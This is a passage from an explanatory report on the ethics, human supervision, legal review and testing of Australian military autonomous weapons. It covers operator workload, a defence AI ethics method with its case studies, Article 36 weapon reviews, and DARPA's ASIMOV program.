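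The proposal would still improve on an officer launching the drone with a vague idea of what it might do. It would give investigators a clear record of what the officer knew and authorised, which bears directly on the responsibility gap. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious, after which the military could update earlier directives from a library. This would save a lot of work, but it would also tempt officers to approve an old directive without considering where the weapon will now be used.

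### How many machines one person can supervise

The main alternative to deciding in advance is to have the machines request human approval during the mission. A Defence Science and Technology Group case study considers a proposed command system in which one operator manages several uninhabited vehicles. The operator might not be able to consider each attack carefully if the vehicles need decisions too often.

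Suppose twelve vehicles each request a decision from one operator every two minutes, and each decision takes 20 seconds. The operator would receive 360 requests an hour, which would take two hours to answer. The operator would have to either spend only 10 seconds on each decision or leave half the requests unanswered.

At that rate, handling six vehicles would keep one person working without a pause. That would be too many in practice, because requests would not arrive at convenient intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives the average time each request waits for the operator.

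| Vehicles | Attention needed per hour | Share of one person's time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,800 seconds | 50% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 2,400 seconds | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 5 | 3,000 seconds | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 6 | 3,600 seconds | 100% | keeps growing |
| 12 | 7,200 seconds | 200% | keeps growing |

An operator with five vehicles is free for a sixth of the hour, but a typical request still waits 50 seconds before the operator looks at it. A bus could easily arrive in that time. Two operators would not be enough for twelve vehicles because they would have no free time. Three operators would each be about as busy as one operator with four vehicles.

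These figures hold only if the operator never slows down, but participants in the 2019 workshop expected that operators would. The Defence Science and Technology Group report lists fatigue, distraction and the burden of switching between tasks among the effects of complex information systems, and says that designers give these effects too little attention. If tiredness raised the average decision time from 20 seconds to 30, even four vehicles would take up the whole hour.

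An army could reduce the operator's workload by having the software refer only doubtful cases. If it referred a quarter of all cases, twelve vehicles would take up a manageable 30 minutes of the operator's time each hour. But the software would then choose the target in the other three-quarters, and the operator would never see any errors it hadn't flagged as doubtful. Alternatively, the operator could approve one plan for all twelve vehicles, but this would again be prior control, and the operator would need something like Devitt's directive.

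### Research on human-machine teams

The Australian Army's framework for robotics describes four ways of dividing work between a person and a machine, according to evidence in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The person can operate the machine remotely, remain "in the loop" while it performs automatic functions, supervise it or assign it tasks, or start the process and leave the machine to act independently. These categories describe the person's intended role, but not whether the person has the time or information to be useful in it.

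Research on human-machine teams studies the person and the machine together. Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, works on the safety of such teams. A reliable drone and a competent operator can still fail as a pair, for instance if the drone hands back control and the operator does not notice. Testing each separately would probably not reveal this problem.

Devitt suggests slowing down fast systems in simulation so that commanders can work through each of the machine's decisions, and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow weeks of uneventful travel as a sequence. In a related approach already used at sea, the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance boat, travels by itself, draws attention to changes and ambiguous events, and switches to remote operation when it needs a person to help avoid a collision.

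Simulations could also show how teams cope with bad information. An officer who has only seen a drone work properly has little basis for deciding what it should do when it fails. Devitt describes an add-on for a military wargame that delays messages, corrupts data and makes sensors less accurate. Subordinates who receive the faulty data may then carry out orders in ways their commander did not intend. The tool needed further development before anyone could validate it, but it would be a good way to check whether a commander understands a directive.

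People would still need to practise together even if simulation were cheap and accurate. Devitt wants commanders to be involved while engineers are still designing the controls, and wants different machines to share common interfaces so that each new drone requires less training. Both suggestions seem sound, though they compete with the pressure to get new weapons into service quickly.

### When a human presence is a formality

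Deane-Peter Baker doubts that putting a person in the loop is the solution. He told Powell that it requires a reliable communications link, and that an army with such a link might as well use a remotely piloted weapon. This leaves out one attraction of autonomy. A single person can supervise several machines if they navigate themselves and need help only occasionally. But that person can supervise far fewer if each machine often needs a considered decision about whether to kill.

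Baker's more serious objection is that nobody really understands whether a human in the loop would improve outcomes, or whether automation bias would lead operators to approve whatever the machine suggested. If operators did that, every attack would have a person's authorisation on record, but civilians would be no safer.

The operator might also take the blame. Devitt and Copeland use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a complex system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who has ten seconds per decision and cannot check the image is in that position, and Devitt would say they lack the awareness and ability to act that responsibility requires. Adding an operator mainly so that someone is accountable therefore does not solve Sparrow's problem, because the army would be punishing someone who could not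 have prevented the death.

Armies can test whether a human operator actually catches an autonomous system's targeting errors. During exercises, they could plant wrong targets among those the system proposes, at realistic speed and workload, and count how many the operator rejects. If an operator approved all of 30 planted errors, the true catch rate would very probably be below 10%. Testers would also need to count the correct targets that the operator rejected, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. If an operator did well supervising three vehicles but failed with twelve, the army would have a reason to assign fewer vehicles. Failure with only three would be a reason not to count human approval as a safeguard at all.

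## A method for managing ethical risk in defence AI projects

Testing whether operators catch a machine's errors is much easier if developers plan for it from the start. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Kate Devitt, Michael Gan, Jason Scholz and Robert Bolia proposed that developers document ethical risks, as they already must for technical ones, so that they deal with ethical problems early in a project. Their technical report came out of the 2019 workshop on ethical AI and carries a notice that it "does not represent an official position of Defence". Defence issued its own policy on AI in 2026.

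### How the workshop chose its topics

The workshop took place in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. The 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including arms companies, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They sat in eight groups, and most groups discussed one military use of AI, such as attacking targets, supplying troops or managing personnel. The organisers left out command because it overlapped with the other uses, although they acknowledged significant evidence that AI would affect command more than anything else.

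Participants posted short claims, or hypotheses, on an online platform called BetterBeliefs. Each had to be something a reasonable person could accept or reject, and participants could post hypotheses they did not believe. Other participants voted on each hypothesis, added evidence for or against it, and rated the quality of the evidence. The organisers reasoned, on Bayesian grounds, that a conclusion is easier to defend if many different people have tested it against independent evidence.

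Only 56 of the 104 used the platform. They posted 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, and cast 964 votes. A hypothesis counted towards the final topics only if more than 80% of voters agreed with it and it had at least three pieces of evidence, at least twelve contributors and a high score for the weight of its evidence. Evidence against a hypothesis lowered that score.

This filter favoured uncontroversial claims. If twelve people voted on a hypothesis and nine agreed, it failed. But developers probably need the most help with questions on which informed people disagree, and hypotheses about those questions were the most likely to be rejected. A good hypothesis could also fail for lack of attention, since the average one received only about eleven votes. Devitt and her co-authors describe the data as patchy and suggest studying the rejected hypotheses later. They also consulted Defence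 and compared the results with existing AI guidelines before choosing the topics, so the final list reflects more than the participants' views.

Devitt had an interest in the platform, declared in the report. She helped design it at the Queensland University of Technology, which owns the intellectual property, and was chief executive of the company that licensed it. The workshop used the platform on a free trial. Devitt told participants about her role and promised to stay out of commercial discussions about it while working for Defence. These steps deal reasonably well with the financial conflict, but a designer of the platform still helped to interpret its results.

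### Five facets and twenty topics

The report groups the topics under five "facets", each with a question for developers to answer.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command; education |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | What would justify trusting it? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; testing and evaluation |
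| Law | How can people use it within the law? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability; explainability |

Sovereign capability is Australia's ability to build and maintain a system without depending on foreign suppliers. Data subjects are mainly Defence personnel whose records an AI system might use, for instance to decide promotions.

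An authority pathway is software that helps a commander make a lawful decision before an attack. Devitt and her co-authors illustrate it with the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers had recorded the airliner's civilian signal, but several crew members remembered identifying it as a fighter, and the captain believed he was facing a coordinated attack. Software that set out the evidence for a civilian aircraft might have changed his mind, provided he had time to look at it.

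The confidence topic includes the problem of objects that fit none of a classifier's categories. A classifier trained to tell tanks from trucks may assign a high confidence score to "tank" when shown a combine harvester, because it has no category for harvesters. It should separately estimate whether the object belongs to any of its categories, since the score for "tank" does not measure this.

Law has its own facet, with no equivalent in Australia's civilian AI principles. But that facet has only two topics, and the list covers proportionality only briefly, under de-escalation. The accountability topic is mostly about keeping records of decisions. The command topic raises the question of who should answer for a bad decision, but the report doesn't settle it.

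### The checklist, the matrix and the plan

The report provides three tools. One is a six-step checklist, with an example of what a developer might write at each step for a drone that searches a valley for an enemy radar.

1. **Describe the military context.** The drone will operate over farmland during a war between states, often without a radio link.
2. **Explain the types of decisions that the AI supports.** It decides whether a signal comes from the right kind of radar and whether to break off an attack.
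3. **Explain how the AI works with its operators and what prevents misuse.** An officer sets the search area and time limit, and the drone will not launch without them.
4. **Explain which ethical frameworks apply.** The developer might adopt the US defence department's AI principles.
5. **Employ experts to guide development.** These could include a military lawyer and someone who studies how operators make mistakes.
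6. **Verify and validate the system.** Engineers check that the drone meets its specification and works in the conditions it will face.

The checklist should reveal when a project's developers have never considered one of these matters. But it has no pass mark, so a developer could answer every item truthfully and still build a dangerous weapon.

The risk matrix is more specific, with a row of eight entries for each project activity. The middle column below shows the report's own example, and the last column shows a row invented for the radar drone.

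| Entry | The report's example | Radar drone |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI project activity | Test whether the camera detects people near a radar |
| Ethical issue | Unjust biases in the algorithm | Trust (safety): the drone may kill civilians beside the target |
| Risk | High | High |
| Actions | Evaluate bias and reduce it | Fly 300 approaches with people in view, at different times of day |
| Timeline | First two quarters | Months 4 to 6, before the design is final |
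| Outcome | Less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders | The drone breaks off all 300 approaches |
| Person responsible | Stakeholder #1 | The chief test engineer, by name |
| Status | 50% complete | Failed: two misses in 180 approaches; retest after a software fix |

The value of the matrix depends on how people fill it in. A reader cannot tell from an entry such as "50% complete" whether the algorithm has become less biased. A manager can see from the drone's row that the system has failed and who has to act. If the corrected drone then broke off all 300 approaches, its true miss rate would very probably be below 1% in those conditions.

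A more serious weakness is that the instructions define risk as the threat an unaddressed issue poses to the project's objectives. A danger to civilians could therefore get a low rating if it was unlikely to delay the project or embarrass the company. A team could correct this by rating possible harm to people separately.

The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger projects whose ethical risk exceeds a threshold, which the report does not specify. It is a formal document that a contractor would write for Defence. It would repeat much of the checklist in more detail and answer the five facet questions. The contractor would also have to explain:

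- at which design milestones it would run legal and ethical tests
- how it would supervise subcontractors
- what training operators and maintenance staff would need
- who would sit on a legal and ethical working group, if the contract required one.

Defence could use the plan to monitor the contractor's progress and prepare for a weapon's legal review. Putting ethics into a contract document is probably the method's strongest idea, because a contractor can hardly ignore something it has to deliver. But the published version is an unapproved draft. It lists an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI" among the documents it depends on, with "XXXX" in place of the reference. It also leaves contractors to describe their own tests and does not define an acceptable result.

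### The command system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the method. It examined the ethical risks of a future command system in which one operator manages many uncrewed vehicles. Dianna Gaetjens did most of the work alone in about eight weeks, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

Gaetjens used an existing research system, Allied IMPACT, as a stand-in. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built it, and in a 2018 exercise it let one person manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle normally needs about four people, so the operator was doing the work of about 68. To give an order, the operator chooses a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a route. She assumed that a future version would also monitor the operator's voice and eye movements, and take over more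 tasks when the operator seemed overloaded.

Gaetjens used a modified version of the checklist, but not the risk matrix or the contractor's plan. She read documents, interviewed specialists, watched a demonstration, and considered the system under each of the twenty topics. She then wrote seven scenarios about the most serious risks.

In one scenario, a tired operator has assigned several vehicles to minor tasks. The software detects the strain and starts allocating vehicles itself, but its designers programmed it not to reassign any that a person has already tasked. It therefore sends less suitable vehicles to urgent missions, and several missions fail. The software notifies the operator of each allocation, but the operator is too busy to read the messages. The scenario shows how two sensible features, helping a tired operator and respecting a human's orders, could combine to cause failures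 for which the operator might be blamed.

In another scenario, one country has lent a drone to another during a joint mission. The mission crosses a border, and troops on the ground need the drone's protection, but the lender's rules of engagement forbid it to operate there. Nobody considered this when the software transferred the drone.

Operators in the 2018 exercise reported some of the most specific problems, and Gaetjens sorted their complaints under the facets. Operators could not acknowledge a message, so a later investigation could not tell whether an operator had seen a warning. When there were several engagements, it was sometimes unclear which one the software's weapons-approval steps referred to. In at least one case, the system reported details of a weapons engagement that did not appear to have gone through those steps. The method helped explain why these faults mattered ethically,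 but operators had already found them by using the system.

Gaetjens and colleagues report no change to the system's design as a result of the study, and nobody had tested the scenarios. Allied IMPACT was also never meant for deployment, so the main results were recommendations that Defence decide who answers for decisions made with AI, train operators and commanders accordingly, and set rules for the data used to build AI. Gaetjens and colleagues call the lack of such policies "critical policy gaps", but they also say they did not have time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, so Defence may already have had some of what they recommended.

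The study was more useful as a test of the method. Gaetjens found the topics helpful for looking at a risk from different angles, but too many for a small team. She suggested rating each topic from 1 to 3 for a given system and spending most of the time on those rated 3. She also wanted a glossary, a guidebook with examples for each tool, and a clearer link between the tools and the facets. The method had no separate topics for screen design, for data as a whole, or for people's ability to challenge an AI system's decision. It also needed more detail on law and on who is accountable for outcomes.

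### Athena AI

The other application, Athena AI, was a real product. The software looks for civilians, protected symbols, and people who are surrendering or injured, and warns the operator not to attack them. Its design draws on minimally-just AI, but it advises the operator instead of vetoing attacks. It is meant for situations such as an attack on a vehicle driving through a town, where the people and buildings at risk change from second to second.

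Roberson and colleagues report that the team planned the screens and the software's rules using scenarios written by a former military lawyer, which involved hard decisions with limited intelligence. Workshops with lawyers, philosophers and human factors specialists then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. Next, the team used a questionnaire from the Open Data Institute to ask what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. The team recorded the risks it identified in an ethical risk matrix, which it revisited at every project milestone.

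According to Roberson and colleagues, this work changed how the team trained the AI and what the operator sees. The team can trace each neural network back to its training data and test results. The screen shows the estimated probability of blast damage and the AI's confidence in its labels. These are sensible features. If the software missed an ambulance, the traceability would help investigators find out why.

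It is hard to say how much of this the method caused, because the team had built ethics into the project from 2018, before the workshop, and some of the team's practices went into the method. Athena AI is therefore better evidence that a small company can follow such a process than that the process improves the product. The project made "improved ethical decision making" a core measure of success, but Roberson and colleagues report no results for it, such as how often the software recognises a surrender or whether operators make fewer mistakes with it.

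As with a veto, the software could make people less careful, because operators may take the absence of a warning as permission to attack. Suppose an operator alone would notice 80% of protected people. If the operator stops looking and relies on software that detects 90%, the force does better, but it does worse if smoke cuts the software's detection rate to 70%. Roberson and colleagues want operators to be trained in when to cross-check the software. This is the right response, but only an experiment could show whether the training works.

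They expected Defence scientists to do an independent evaluation, and researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast to develop measures based on the method and on Australia's military ethics doctrine. In 2023, UNSW cadets also worked with Athena AI in the checkpoint experiment. That experiment examined how people use the software and does not show whether any armed force relies on it in combat.

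### Whether the method is a facade

Critics of AI ethics often say that principles and checklists let an organisation look responsible without changing what it builds. The method is open to this criticism because developers fill in most of the forms about their own products. Developers can also profit from a good ethical reputation. Roberson and colleagues report that the reputation Athena AI gained through the process led to business growth.

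Devitt and her co-authors partly anticipated the problem. Workshop participants had pointed out that existing AI principles often conflict and achieve little without a clear method and proper governance. The report therefore offers questions and tools instead of more principles, and it calls for a particular person to be accountable for each risk. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that ethics documents are vague. If the drone's matrix names the chief test engineer and records two missed people, the company cannot easily claim later that it did not know.

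The reply is weaker if a company does not want to find problems. It could choose easy tests, rate the risks as low and give responsibility to someone too junior to delay the project. Neither case study describes a team abandoning a feature or postponing a release because of an entry in a form.

Roberson and colleagues conclude that ethical design in the defence industry will require mandates, for example in the rules for buying and testing equipment. They also set up a community of practice for people who do this work in Australia. The TAS centre's later toolkit for responsible AI in defence also gives developers practical help. This help is valuable to companies that want to design ethically, but Defence would need to check the work of companies that don't. It could start by asking for the completed matrix before it buys a system, and by having someone outside the company repeat the tests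 for the most serious risks.

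## Legal review of autonomous weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The review must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions. Defence's 2026 policy on AI repeats the requirement for weapons that use AI.

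Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty to review weapons begins early and covers more than guns and missiles. He counts state-funded university research on new weapons as "study", so some Australian academic projects may themselves need a light review. He also thinks software counts as a means of warfare if it helps people choose targets, even if they make the final decision. His examples include Lavender, an Israeli program that marks suspected members of armed groups for human analysts to check. On this reading, Athena AI would probably need a review too.

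### How lawyers review an ordinary weapon

In Australia, legal officers conduct the reviews, following an internal Australian Defence Force guide. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Damian Copeland writes that states conducting reviews generally follow four steps. Copeland, a colonel and Queensland researcher, was then the Defence Force's director of operations and international law.

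1. Decide whether the item is a weapon, means or method of warfare under the state's own definitions.
2. Check whether any treaty or other rule specifically prohibits or restricts it, as the Ottawa Convention does for anti-personnel mines.
3. Check it against the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects.
4. Apply national policy, which may be stricter than the law.

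The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use. A reviewer assessing a rifle does not consider whether a particular soldier will aim it at a civilian, because soldiers and their commanders are responsible for that. Some weapons are lawful only for certain uses. Buchan gives the example of incendiary weapons, which a reviewer could allow against empty vehicles and buildings but not against people.

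Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) report in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* that the Netherlands had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without attaching conditions. These conditions bind the whole of the Dutch armed forces, whereas the Belgian review commission only gives advice. The Dutch record suggests that reviewers there do more than approve whatever the military wants to buy, although it does not show whether troops obey the conditions.

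A weapon can pass a legal review and still be unethical. Some lawyers argue that reviewers must also apply the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of armed conflict that appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Reviewers might then be able to consider Sparrow's argument from respect. Buchan disagrees with these lawyers because he finds too little support for such a requirement in what states do. He treats the clause only as a guide to interpreting other rules.

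### Why autonomy makes the review harder

Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider the traditional review too narrow for weapons that choose their own targets, because the software in these weapons performs some of the tasks required by the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. When reviewing a rifle, by contrast, a reviewer can leave those rules to the soldier who fires it.

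In his work on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, Tim McFarland holds that the law's duties fall on people rather than machines, and that software, however complex, is part of the weapon they use. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon therefore still has a duty to take precautions, but can fulfil it only by knowing roughly how the weapon will behave. The weapon's legal review may be the best source of that knowledge.

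This knowledge is hard to get if nobody can explain the software's test results, if battle differs from its training data, or if the software changes after the review because it keeps learning or an enemy tampers with it. Buchan therefore wants to require technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer could restrict the system to defensive uses or stable environments, require constant human control, or reject it.

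The Australian Mission in Geneva has said it is a "logical impossibility" for uncontrolled or unpredictable systems to pass legal review. That is true only if reviewers recognise unpredictability and set a strict limit on it. Article 36 contains no such limit, and most complex systems are predictable in some conditions but not in others.

### Copeland's functional approach

Copeland's solution is to add a "functional review", which examines each thing the software does that the rules on targeting govern. Flying to the search area would normally fall outside it, but identifying a target would not. For each function, the reviewer:

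- identifies the relevant rules and the standard of compliance they require
- describes where and how the force will use the weapon
- obtains technical and performance data
- assesses the legal risk in each setting, using realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics
- decides how much human control the function needs and who is responsible for it
- looks for legal risks from unreliable, unpredictable or unexplainable behaviour.

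The advantage of this approach is that it can show a weapon to be lawful in a desert but not in a town. Copeland would also have lawyers review the weapon throughout its life. They would first tell the designers what the law requires, then determine, before anyone uses the weapon in war, whether it is lawful, and finally monitor it in service. He has since expanded the approach into a book, announced in ESIL's *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

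The Australian Defence Force put the functional review into a new third part of its guide. In March 2024 Copeland expected a trial of 12 to 24 months, so Defence should by now have some idea of how well it works.

The hardest item on Copeland's list is the standard of compliance. The law forbids attacks on civilians but does not specify an acceptable error rate for software, so two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. One might, like Arkin, ask only whether the weapon does better than soldiers, while the other might demand much more.

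Functions that work separately can also fail in combination. A drone may recognise trucks and detect bystanders accurately, but if it checks for bystanders ten seconds before impact, someone may arrive in that time. The reviewer needs tests of the whole attack as well as of each function.

### One weapon from intended use to conditions

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. If the army wanted one that could recognise military trucks, an officer would set the search area and a time limit, and the munition would select the truck.

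The traditional steps cause little difficulty because the warhead is an ordinary explosive and no treaty specifically prohibits munitions of this kind. In the functional review, the reviewer then considers how the munition distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones, whether it detects people nearby, and whether it can break off its dive. The munition cannot weigh civilian harm against the value of destroying a truck, so the reviewer leaves that judgement to the officer, who must make it before launch.

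Next come the test results. The table uses invented figures and assumes five military trucks in each search area.

| Setting | Civilian trucks present | Civilian trucks labelled military | Military trucks labelled military | Share of "military" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country, clear day | 20 | 1% | 98% | 4% |
| Town, clear day | 200 | 1% | 98% | 29% |
| Town, heavy rain | 200 | 9% | 90% | 80% |

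The software is equally accurate in the first two settings, but its "military" labels are about seven times as likely to be wrong in the town because there are many more civilian trucks for it to mislabel. A condition that only excluded bad weather would therefore be inadequate.

A sensible reviewer might approve the munition only for open country in clear weather, with a short time limit and recent surveillance showing almost no civilian traffic. Even then, the reviewer would have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Buchan gives a similar example of an armed ground vehicle that identifies people well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed on rough ground. He suggests giving commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. The April 2024 version of the Australian guide, which he cites, allows for approvals of this kind, accompanied by "employment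 considerations".

These conditions protect civilians only if the people who launch the munition know them. Buchan quotes the report of a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney, where several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the circumstances in which the reviewer had approved a weapon for use. Devitt's advance control directive would be a natural place to record these conditions.

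### When a changed weapon needs another review

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers McKee and Colclough describe a scenario discussed at a May 2025 symposium, in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognised them. Engineers then updated the software. McKee and Colclough note that in a real war such updates might have to happen within hours.

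Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, and lawyers disagree about when a modified weapon becomes new. Buchan argues that the change must be material, such as altering defensive software so that it attacks enemy networks, rather than making a drone lighter to save fuel. According to Varella (2024) in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 2*, the International Committee of the Red Cross has advised concentrating on changes to a system's function or effects. Sanders and Copeland suggest reviewing small changes in the field and sending large ones to a more senior level. Buchan rejects the view, which he attributes to the Australian guide and to Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, that weapons need continuous review throughout their lives.

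The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to whether a weapon needs another legal review, as the loitering munition shows. Suppose the tyre trick reduces its recognition of military trucks from 98% to 30% in open country. The munition finds fewer real targets but makes as many false identifications as before, so the share of its "military" labels that are wrong rises from 4% to 12%. The test results behind its approval no longer apply, even though the weapon has not changed.

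Engineers then retrain the software and raise recognition to 95%. The retraining also raises the rate at which the software labels civilian trucks as military from 1% to 3%, perhaps because some farm trucks carry tyres. The share of wrong labels barely falls, to 11%, and three times as many civilian trucks are at risk. Anyone who looked only at the recognition score would think the update had solved the problem.

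This example supports the Australian approach in practice, even if Buchan is right about what the treaty strictly requires. Someone has to monitor the weapon in service to notice when a material change has occurred or the enemy has made the old evidence unreliable. After each update, engineers should repeat the original tests and add new ones for the situation that prompted it. If errors exceed those the reviewer accepted, the force should stop using the munition until a lawyer has reviewed it again.

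McKee and Colclough propose ways to speed up legal review in the US Army. Lawyers in combat units could do the first review, regional headquarters could approve changes to a system that has already passed, and a central board could give priority to urgent cases. Regional approval seems the most practical, because the team could start from the evidence used in the original review. Review by unit lawyers is riskier, because they may lack technical advice and face pressure from colleagues who need the weapon immediately. Buchan also doubts that battlefield reviews of complex AI would draw on enough expertise.

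Software that learns while in service is harder to review because it can change without anyone issuing an update. Repeated field reviews may be enough if it only learns to save fuel in a crosswind, but not if it changes how it identifies military trucks. The simplest safeguard is to lock the recognition software before launch and use data from each mission to prepare a later update, which engineers can test. This limits adaptation during a mission, but the loss is probably small for a weapon that destroys itself in its first attack.

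### States as judges of their own weapons

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I, but a 2019 count cited by Buchan found fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Even these countries usually keep the results secret, partly because they contain technical details that an enemy could exploit. Nobody outside the government can then check whether the reviewer asked the right questions. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Australia and Lethal Autonomous Weaponry* (2024) adds that no outside body can hold a state to account for failing in its duty to review new weapons, and calls for a stronger review process.

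The Queensland lawyers accept much of this criticism but think reviews are worth improving. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders made their main defence of reviews in *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a University of Queensland article. They argue, among other things, that a reviewer can attach limits to a generally lawful weapon, for example by advising against using artillery near civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk to them.

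Liivoja has since argued, in the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, that it is a mistake to treat reviews as an alternative to a treaty. If states banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, someone would still have to judge whether each new weapon was unpredictable. He also counts it as progress that Estonia and Finland have formalised their review procedures and that France has issued instructions for its reviewers.

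His argument about treaties is convincing, and the campaign group Article 36 partly agrees with it. In *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes*, the group expects reviews to help put any new treaty into practice. But it wants a specific legal duty of human control for reviewers to apply, because it thinks reviews alone cannot deal with growing autonomy. He and the group disagree more about whether existing law gives reviewers enough guidance than about whether to review weapons.

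Australia has responded to secrecy mainly by sharing methods. It convened expert meetings in Sydney in 2023 and 2024. The first produced a list of 30 elements of possible good practice, which *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Sanders and Cavdarski, Lieber Institute, 2024) describes as still at an early stage. Copeland chaired the second, which drew experts from eight states (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024). At a third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts presented their national procedures (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

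The people promoting these reforms know the work well but are not independent of it. According to Law and the Future of War's *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, Copeland has been a director of International Weapons Review, a legal practice that specialises in reviewing new weapons, besides his military and university posts. This is a reason to have outsiders test his approach, though it does not make the approach wrong.

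Sharing methods can help countries that have never conducted a review, and could reduce the cost of testing for everyone. It does little about states judging their own weapons, because a government can adopt all 30 elements and still approve a bad weapon in secret. The organisation Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have suggested stronger measures, such as publishing some results, involving independent bodies in enforcement, and automatically reviewing a weapon again when new evidence of harm appears.

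Defence could adopt part of this without revealing how its weapons work. For the loitering munition, it could publish that a review took place, the general conditions on use and the events that would require another review, while keeping the test data secret. Defence would have to withhold some conditions, because an enemy that learned the munition was not approved for towns might hide its trucks there. It could show the withheld conditions to a security-cleared reviewer from outside the department, who could also check whether the test results support the approval.

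## Testing whether an autonomous system is ready for ethical decisions

Even an independent reviewer can only judge a weapon on the evidence available. That evidence comes from assurance, the engineering term for testing and analysis which show that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Assurance is fairly routine for an aircraft's brakes but much harder for software that has to tell combatants from civilians, because nobody can list every situation the software will face.

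In June 2024 the Australian National University and DST Group held a workshop on this problem for people from Defence, industry and universities. Assaad, in *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, points out that the law requires safety assurance for safety-critical systems but does not yet require anyone to assure that an autonomous system is trustworthy. Her policy brief makes four recommendations:

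- agree on what "trust" means in each specific context
- draw up a taxonomy of what autonomous and AI systems can and cannot do in each context
- educate people about those abilities and limits, so that their trust is better calibrated
- have several disciplines, and the people affected, design the resulting measures together.

These preparations for testing are sensible, but they don't specify how much evidence would be enough. The brief's most concrete idea is a comparison with ANCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Australia and New Zealand. The ratings are voluntary, yet manufacturers compete for good ones. Competition probably wouldn't be enough to support a rating for military drones, because armed forces often keep test results secret. Defence would have to insist on a rating when it buys them.

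### What a clean test record can show

A drone that wrongly attacks a protected person once in every 1,000 missions would have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. Testers who see no mistakes in 3,000 trials can therefore conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A few hundred trials without a mistake would not be enough, and every failure raises the number required.

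| Failures seen | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

At 20 live flights a day, 3,000 trials would take 150 days. A simulator could run them much faster, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation matches the battlefield.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. If only 30 of the 3,000 include someone surrendering, a drone with a perfect record could still fail in almost 10% of such cases. Similarly, if the trials are slight variations on the same 30 scenes, and the drone's mistakes depend on the scene and not on the variations, the testers effectively have only 30 trials.

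### DARPA's plan to score ethics

The US agency DARPA is trying to develop something like a car safety rating for the ethics of autonomous weapons. Its funding call, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes a 24-month programme in two phases that funds ways to test weapons, but not the weapons or their software.

The two central terms are ethical difficulty, which is roughly how hard it is to act rightly in a situation, and ethical readiness, which is how well a system can perform in such situations. The call leaves contractors to work out how to measure both.

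Contractors have to build simulators that generate many versions of a scenario, with the camera, infrared, laser and radar data that a weapon would receive. They make the scenarios harder by, for example, reducing communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. For a drone hunting a radar, the easiest version might be a radar in an empty valley. Harder versions could put a family beside the radar, jam the drone's link to its commander, or disguise an ambulance as the radar's support truck.

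The score would have a separate level for each of the US defence department's five AI principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A system might be at level 5 for "responsible" and level 8 for "equitable". The score is modelled on the scale of technology readiness levels, which dates from the 1970s.

To calculate these levels, testers need "test ports", where they can read the software's intermediate steps as well as its final decision. This is a good requirement because the final decision alone would not reveal whether a drone spared a family because it took them into account or only because it failed to detect the radar.

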